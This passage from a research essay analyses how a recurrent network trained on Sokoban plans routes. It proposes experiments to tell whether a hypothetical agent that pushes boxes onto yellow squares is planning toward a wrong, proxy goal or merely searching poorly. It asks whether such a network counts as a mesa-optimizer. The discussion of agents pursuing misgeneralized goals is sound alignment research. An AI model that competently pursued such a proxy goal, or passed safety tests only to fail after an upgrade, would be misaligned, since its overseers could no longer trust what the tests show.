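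The details of the experiment favour this reading. The network started in a state it would be unlikely to reach by itself. With two squares left on each route, the longer route won because it had grown in a straight line and so arrived with higher activity. Changing the head start by one square was enough to reverse the choice, which should not happen if the network has a stable preference for longer or shorter routes.

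Both readings accept the same mechanism but disagree about whether the objective includes a penalty for each step. For deciding whether the target was wrong, search bias is the better description, because both routes ended on the same square. The network usually saves steps because of the order in which it builds routes, and the saving disappears when that order changes, so crediting it with an objective that includes speed would be too generous.

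A follow-up could test for the bias without editing the hidden state. Since turning kernels are weaker than straight ones, the network might choose a long straight route over a shorter one with many bends even when it starts with an empty memory. If that happened regularly, the bias would affect ordinary play and not just an artificial starting state. The network may also be somewhat sensitive to route length, which the researchers' summary leaves out. According to their informal notes, one channel seems to hold alternative routes, and removing it led to slightly longer solutions on some levels.

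### Choices that flip for no visible reason

Taufeeque and colleagues have no explanation for the third case, in which moving the agent by one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

The agent can also change its choice while playing. In a level from 2024 with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps right, returned to its starting point and went left. When the researchers wrote one of the paths into the hidden state on the first step, the agent kept to that path.

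Some flips are sensible, because the agent's position affects how many moves a plan takes. But there is a limit to how much one square can matter. Let A and B be the numbers of moves that two plans need from the old starting square, and A′ and B′ the numbers from the new one. The agent can always step back to the old square, so each number changes by at most 1. If the first plan was at least as short before the change and the second is at least as short after it, then

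B − A ≤ (B′ + 1) − (A′ − 1) ≤ 2

An agent that picks the shortest plan can therefore switch only between plans that differ by at most two moves. If a solver finds that the DRC switches between plans that differ by six, saving moves can't be the reason. The bound doesn't apply when the walls change, because a single extra wall can force a long detour. In that case, the solver has to work out both plans again.

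The winner-takes-all mechanism may explain the flips, since a shift of one square might decide a near-tie by changing which segments meet first. If so, flips should be common when two routes connect at almost the same tick and rare otherwise. Nobody seems to have tested this, and flips that occurred when one route was far ahead would need another explanation.

Whatever its cause, a flip is weak evidence about the target if the boxes end up on the same kind of square either way. In the box-pusher, it would be worrying if a box went to yellow from one starting position and to the cross from the next square over, because that would suggest that neither feature is a settled target and that the outcome depends on which route the agent happens to select.

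### Diagnosing the box-pusher

Suppose the box-pusher plays the detour split levels and leaves the crosses empty. It may be planning toward yellow, or planning toward the crosses but failing on the way. Three tests can help distinguish these cases.

The experimenter starts by decoding the agent's plan just before the first push and following it from each box to its end. A plan that reaches a yellow square is evidence that the target is wrong. A plan that stops on bare floor, or reaches a cross by an impossible or wasteful route, suggests a poor search.

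However, a break may only be a misread arrow, which is more likely on a long route. Raw activity in the path channels can help distinguish a misread arrow from a fading plan. A fading plan's activity weakens steadily, and the plan tends to break off at a similar distance in different levels, whereas activity is strong on both sides of a misread arrow.

The walking route needs a separate check. In the one-box detour level, the box's route takes only five pushes, but the agent must first walk ten moves to get below the box. Ten moves is close to the distance at which box plans faded on the 40-by-40 board. We don't know whether walking plans fade at a similar distance, but if they do, the network could have a sound plan for the box and still fail to get below it.

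The second test gives the network extra thinking steps, or slightly larger recurrent weights to extend its reach, and records where the boxes go. If more boxes end up on yellow, the search was working toward yellow. If more end up on the crosses, the original failure was probably in the search.

Results on a single level can mislead, so the experimenter needs to compare totals over many levels. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that with six thinking steps, a network solved 6.87% of levels that it had failed without them, but failed 2.23% that it had solved. It solved another 5.26% either way but earned less reward with the thinking steps. It solved one level from the public collection with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more, while another level required 128.

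If extra thinking steps don't improve performance, the target may still be right. The zig-zag failures came from a weak search, and no number of thinking steps fixed them. Extra steps also may not help once the agent has chosen a poor route, because the chosen route suppresses the alternatives. Weight scaling tests something different, but a lack of improvement is hard to interpret there too, because the scaling factor may be too small to help or large enough to disturb the network. It makes sense to try several factors and keep only those that don't hurt performance on the familiar controls.

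The third test changes the layout in ways that should not matter to an agent with a fixed target. For example, the experimenter can swap the yellow square and the cross in the symmetrical one-box detour level and leave everything else the same. An agent planning toward yellow should then take the box to the other side. An agent whose search favours one direction should take it to the same side as before, so it would put half its boxes on yellow over many pairs of original and swapped levels. Such a bias is plausible because the DRC's weights break ties in favour of "down" over "right".

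The experimenter can then move the player by one square and make small changes to the walls. The table gives the expected results if only one thing is wrong.

| Test | Planning toward yellow | Planning toward the cross, but the plan fades | Planning toward the cross, but by a poor route |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the decoded plan | Yellow square | Bare floor | Cross |
| More thinking steps | More boxes on yellow, if there is room to improve | Little change | Little change once a route has won |
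| Recurrent weights × 1.2 | More boxes on yellow, or no change | More boxes on crosses | Hard to predict |
| Yellow and cross swapped | Box changes sides | Box still stops short | Plan still ends at the cross, perhaps by a better or worse route |
| Player moved one square | Still yellow | Still stops short if the route is long | Route may flip |

An agent can also have both faults at once, with the weak search hiding the wrong target. In a hypothetical large split level, the boxes start in the middle of a zig-zag, with the yellow squares at one end and the crosses at the other. The agent leaves every box partway along a lane. Its decoded plans end on bare floor, and adding thinking steps makes no difference, so it looks like a planner that can't search far enough. If multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 then brings the boxes to the yellow squares, the search was too weak and the target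 was also wrong.

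## Which results would support the mesa-optimizer account of misgeneralization?

A box-pusher that reliably brings its boxes to yellow squares has the wrong behavioural objective, but that alone doesn't make it a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer account of its failure makes four claims:

1. The network searches, meaning that it builds several partial or complete plans and selects among them.
2. An objective represented in the network guides the selection.
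3. That objective is the proxy, "boxes on yellow".
4. The search for that objective is what sends the boxes to the wrong squares.

Each claim can be false even if the ones before it are true. A network might search without a represented objective if its weights make routes start at yellow squares. It might also search for routes to the crosses while quick habits push the boxes onto yellow. Since all four claims must hold, the whole account can't be more probable than its least probable claim. If the first claim has a probability of 80%, and the other three have probabilities of 60%, 90% and 90%, each assuming the earlier claims are true, then the whole account has a probability of about 39%.

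So far, researchers have studied only the first two claims in the DRC, and they have reached different conclusions.

### Does the DRC search?

In a 2024 paper, revised in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues reported with low confidence that the DRC doesn't search. In their later paper on path channels, they say that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and present the DRC as one, with an internal planning process and a learned value function. All four researchers on the later paper had worked on the earlier one, and both papers study the same trained network. The method changed from relying mostly on probes to reading individual channels and the weights between them.

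The finding was negative partly because the 2024 team could not find separate values for different plans. The team trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of the reward still to come. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that estimate, depending on the layer, but probes that read one square at a time explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. Pictures of the one-square readings showed no separate values along different routes.

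But the critic produces a single number for the agent's current situation. Training pushes that number towards the reward the agent will go on to receive, so the critic doesn't need a separate value for a route that the agent is about to drop. The later paper found a different kind of value in the path channels, where the strength of the activity determines which route the agent keeps. A probe trained to predict the critic's output could easily miss that value.

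The other reason was that the number of thinking steps the DRC needed for a level had little relation to the number of positions A* had to examine. This is weak evidence against search in general, because A* examines positions one after another, while the DRC extends routes all over the board at once. On open floor, there are 2d² + 2d + 1 squares within d steps of a starting square, so for d = 10 a serial search that spread evenly would visit 221 squares one by one. A network that extends every route by one square per update would reach them all in ten updates, or complete a ten-step route in five if it grew from both ends. Its thinking time should therefore depend on the length of the solution, as the 2024 team found for the DRC.

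The A* count also depends on the estimate that guides A*. The team's estimate added up the distance from each box to its nearest target and ignored walls, so it worked better on open floor than in a crowded level. The comparison suggests that the DRC doesn't work like A*, but the DRC could still search in another way.

In 2024, the team had also seen the DRC replace one plan with another, but had not seen it hold two at once. The later paper shows two complete routes active together on a purpose-built board, until competition between directions removes one. How often this happens in ordinary levels is less clear. The pruning test on 512 levels suggests that the network often drops parts of plans, but it counted plans that weakened, not pairs of rival plans.

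### How much depends on the definition

An appendix to the later paper lists four components that every search algorithm needs. The researchers' findings suggest the following counterparts in the DRC.

| Component | In A* | In the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| State representation | A record of the whole position | Route segments spread over the board, with each box handled separately |
| Transition model | Rules for what each move leads to | Kernels that extend routes, and signals that stop them |
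| Heuristic, which decides what to explore next | Distance so far plus an estimate of the distance left | A preference for straight lines, and for growing towards boxes and targets if they are at most 10 to 15 squares apart |
| Value function, which picks the final plan | Length of the finished route | Strength of the activity along a route |

The state representation and the value function are the loosest matches. When A* reaches the end of a plan, it has a record of where every box would stand. The DRC's state representation is "not unified", as the researchers put it, so it's unclear whether the network ever represents the board a whole plan would produce.

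This matters because the 2024 definition of search requires the agent to evaluate the "predicted outcomes" of its plans. A sceptic can say that a route's strength only reflects how it grew. A route is strong if it ran in a straight line from a nearby target and met no wall, which requires no judgement about the resulting position. The best reply is that running into a wall is a bad outcome and weakens the route for that reason. This shows that the network distinguishes possible routes from impossible ones, which is a form of evaluation, though a more limited one than comparing how good two possible results would be.

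Taufeeque and colleagues vary in how they describe their result. On one talk slide, they claim to have found only "sort of a value function" but also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. One version of their paper has "learned search" and "value function" in its title, while the version published at ICLR in 2026 has "planning" instead.

Under a loose definition, the DRC would count as a mesa-optimizer, but the label would then mean little. For example, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a write-up of a small project that led to the Sokoban research, describes a network that marks dead ends in a maze until only the path between two points remains. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because the method can connect any two points. But a maze without loops has only one path between them, so the network never has to choose between paths.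 The write-up adds that the network can optimize for so few goals that it isn't very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers.

The DRC qualifies as a planner under Guez and colleagues' behavioural definition, regardless of how it works internally. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer is much stricter because it also requires an explicitly represented objective.

The evidence supports the claim that the DRC searches fairly well for the route of a single box. The evidence is weaker for whole solutions, because the DRC's switching between boxes remains unexplained.

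### Does an objective guide the selection?

For the box-pusher, ranking routes by the strength of their activity would show an objective only if the ranking depended on where the boxes end up. The experiment in which the DRC kept a longer route can't show that dependence, because both routes led to the same target.

A variation on that experiment could support the mesa-optimizer account. An experimenter would write two unfinished routes for one box into the starting hidden state, one leading to a yellow square and the other to a cross. Both routes would have the same length, number of turns and strength. The experimenter would swap the yellow square and the cross in half of the levels, so that a preference for one direction would cancel out. If the network selects routes by where they end, the route to yellow should usually survive.

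The experimenter could then gradually add activity to the cross route until the network selected it half of the time. The amount added would measure how much a yellow destination influences the network's selection. If the network selected the cross route half of the time without added activity, it would not favour either yellow or the cross over the other. A third route to bare floor would show whether the network favours either feature over no target.

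A win for the yellow route would still have two possible explanations. The agent could be planning toward the wrong target, or, if the kernels that start routes respond to yellow, the route could win simply because the yellow square keeps adding new activity to it.

This would still be an objective in a loose sense, because the network would favour any route that ended on yellow, but it probably would not be one in Hubinger's sense.

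### Does the search cause the failure?

Testing whether the objective is a proxy requires the box-pusher and its split levels, not the ordinary DRC.

Even if the box-pusher plans routes to yellow, it might still push its boxes out of habit rather than by following those plans. The experimenter could test this by erasing the memory in the path channels, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the ordinary DRC. This edit removes whatever the network has built up over several steps but leaves its quick reactions to the picture intact.

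If the agent uses plans to bring boxes to yellow, erasing this memory should lower the proxy solve rate on detour split levels about as much as it lowers the solve rate on detour controls, which have full targets. If boxes still reach yellow nearly as often, quick reactions are probably enough to get them there. A large drop wouldn't by itself show that the agent was planning, since the erasure might make it play badly in general. The drop would be more convincing if editing the target also made the agent push boxes somewhere else by a competent route.

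The network's training history offers another test. Taufeeque and colleagues followed the competition between directions through saved copies of the network. They calculated

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|)

where s is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and c is the average weight to the channels for other directions. The measure starts at about −1 and reaches +1, the pattern needed for competition, after about 19 million training steps, which is less than 1% of the total. It reaches +1 as soon as s is positive and c is negative, however small they are, so this date marks when the pattern appeared. The weights kept growing for long afterwards.

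For the box-pusher, an experimenter could compare this date with when the agent starts to prefer yellow. If the preference appeared on easy levels before the competition did, it probably began as a habit, although the planning mechanism could have taken it over later. If detours to yellow and detours to full targets both started to succeed once the planning mechanism was in place, that would suggest the same mechanism produces both.

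### What different patterns of results would mean

In every row below, the agent solves most familiar control levels. "Target channels" are the channels that mark targets in the hidden state.

| Behaviour on split levels | Extra thinking steps | Target readout | Target editing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes reach yellow, even by detours missing from training | More boxes on yellow | Plans end on yellow | Editing the target channels moves the plan, and the box takes whatever detour the new destination needs | Planning toward a proxy |
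| Boxes reach yellow, even by detours missing from training | More boxes on yellow | Plans end on yellow | Editing the target channels has no effect, but swapping the yellow and cross signals where they enter the path channels moves the plan | Built-in destination |
| Boxes reach yellow by familiar routes but get trapped when they need a detour | No change | No complete route when a detour is needed | The box goes straight towards the new target, into the trap | Heuristics |
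| Boxes get trapped or stop on bare floor | More boxes on crosses, or no change | Plans end on crosses, or break off on the way | The plan turns towards the new target, but the box often fails to arrive | Search failure |
| Boxes reach yellow, even by detours missing from training | No change | Plans end on yellow | No edit moves the plan without disrupting play | Undecided |
| Some boxes end on yellow and others on crosses | Different from level to level | Plans end on both | Edits work only in some levels | Undecided |

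The tests differ greatly in how much they can tell us. Take the invented solve rates from the box-pusher experiment. On familiar split levels, the planner reached yellow in 77% of cases and the agent with habits in 76%. On detour split levels, the figures were 74% and 22%. If a new agent succeeds in 15 of 20 independent familiar levels, the likelihood ratio between planning and habits is

(0.77/0.76)¹⁵ · (0.23/0.24)⁵ ≈ 0.98

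so the result is useless for choosing between them. The same score on detour levels gives

(0.74/0.22)¹⁵ · (0.26/0.78)⁵ ≈ 330,000

in favour of planning. The real rates would be uncertain, and a habit that nobody had thought of might do better than 22%, so no one should take the second number literally. But a few well-designed detours are clearly worth more than thousands of familiar levels.

A perfect score on detour levels can't distinguish planning toward a represented proxy from a built-in destination, because both predict the same play. Thinking steps and target readout can't distinguish them either, so the conclusion depends on the editing experiments. Showing a built-in destination requires both a failed edit to the target channels and a successful swap at the path channels, because the failed edit alone could mean that the experimenter missed some channels.

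If the network turned out to have a built-in destination, the mesa-optimizer account would be wrong under the strict definition. It would still be right that the network works out new routes to the wrong target and reaches it more often with more time to compute, which is much of what people expect from a mesa-optimizer. Describing that behavior directly would be clearer than arguing about whether to call the network a mesa-optimizer.

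### Results that would count against the account

Some results would count against the account even if the other tests favoured it. For example, if extra thinking steps led the agent to push boxes onto crosses instead of yellow squares, the search would seem to be working toward the intended target, and the failure would come from acting too early.

Another result against the account would be a mismatch between plan and action. Suppose the decoded plan, checked for misread arrows, ended on a cross just before the first push, but the agent then pushed the box to yellow. If this happened regularly, the plan would not explain the failure. It would also count against the account if erasing the path channels' memory ruined the detours to full targets but left the detours to yellow intact.

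If an agent takes unfamiliar detours to reach full targets but never to reach lone yellow squares, it is probably not planning toward yellow, unless lone yellow squares give too weak a signal. If a network's choice between two written routes never depended on where they ended, the network would lack the kind of objective that the account requires.

Failing to find something is usually weaker evidence than finding it. For example, the network ranked routes by a quantity that the 2024 value probe missed because the probe wasn't trained to detect it.

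### What a success in Sokoban would not show

If the box-pusher passed every test, we would have a real example of ordinary reinforcement learning producing an agent that plans competently toward a wrong target. But we still wouldn't know how often such agents arise, or whether other cases of goal misgeneralization have the same cause.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the DRC because earlier work had shown that it benefits from extra computation and because it is small enough to analyse in detail. The experimenter would also design the training levels to keep yellow and cross together and to reward planning. A success under these conditions would therefore be weak evidence about an agent trained for some other purpose.

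Sokoban favours planning because one careless push can lose a level. Foresight matters far less in CoinRun, where the agent may have needed little more than a habit of moving right. Gopher's needless question about the value of 6 is even harder to trace to a search. The evidence that the Sokoban agent plans is convincing because it comes from tests on that agent, and the CoinRun agent and Gopher would need the same tests before their failures could be explained in the same way.

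The type of planning also varies between networks and games. Bush and colleagues found that the Sokoban agent's planning resembles bidirectional search, but a DRC trained on Mini PacMan seems to plan only forwards, over a varying horizon. If that agent pursued a wrong target, we wouldn't detect its planning by looking for routes that grow backwards from the target.

Smaller changes to the network matter too. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested a DRC with one layer and one tick per action. Like the DRC(3,3), it solved more levels when given extra time to think, and a probe could read its box plans with an F1 score of 72.3%. But the levels it solved only with extra thinking didn't have longer solutions, whereas those for the DRC(3,3) did, and it predicted distant pushes less accurately.

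Their ResNet has no memory, so thinking steps can't help it. A probe that read all its layers predicted box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the plan didn't improve over successive steps of play. An experimenter would have to look for a plan that improves from layer to layer instead.

These tests would be even harder to apply to language models. They work in Sokoban because a target is a square on the board and a plan is a series of arrows. Taufeeque and colleagues note that a language model's goals probably make sense only at a higher level of abstraction, and they consider it an open question whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. They hope that if such agents do search, researchers will be able to find, audit and correct their goals.

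Even if the box-pusher's mechanism turned out to be unusual, researchers could use it to test new methods for finding goals inside networks. If a method failed on a small network whose goal they already knew, they would have little reason to trust it on a large one.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Someone concerned mainly about harm could object that the focus on search is misplaced, because an agent that competently pursues a wrong target can do damage whether it plans, follows a built-in destination or relies on a very large set of habits. Shah and colleagues have good reason to define goal misgeneralization without reference to search. If safety researchers looked only for explicit search, they could clear a dangerous agent because its computation was too messy to fit the definition. Large networks may well be messy in this way, with no clean division between a search procedure and the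 objective it optimizes.

This objection is right about which agents deserve concern. No one should have to prove that an agent is a mesa-optimizer before acting on evidence that it pursues the wrong target, and failing to find planning in an agent shouldn't be taken as proof that it is safe.

Behaviour in tested situations is a poor guide to behaviour in untested ones unless we know something about its cause. Two box-pushers might both fail on large detour levels and leave their boxes short of the yellow squares, one because it relies on habits and the other because it plans toward yellow but can't extend its routes far enough. A safety test that gave neither agent extra thinking time or stronger recurrent weights might rate them as equally harmless. An upgrade that lengthened the planner's routes could then let it fill the yellow squares on levels where it had always failed, but might do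 nothing for the agent with habits.
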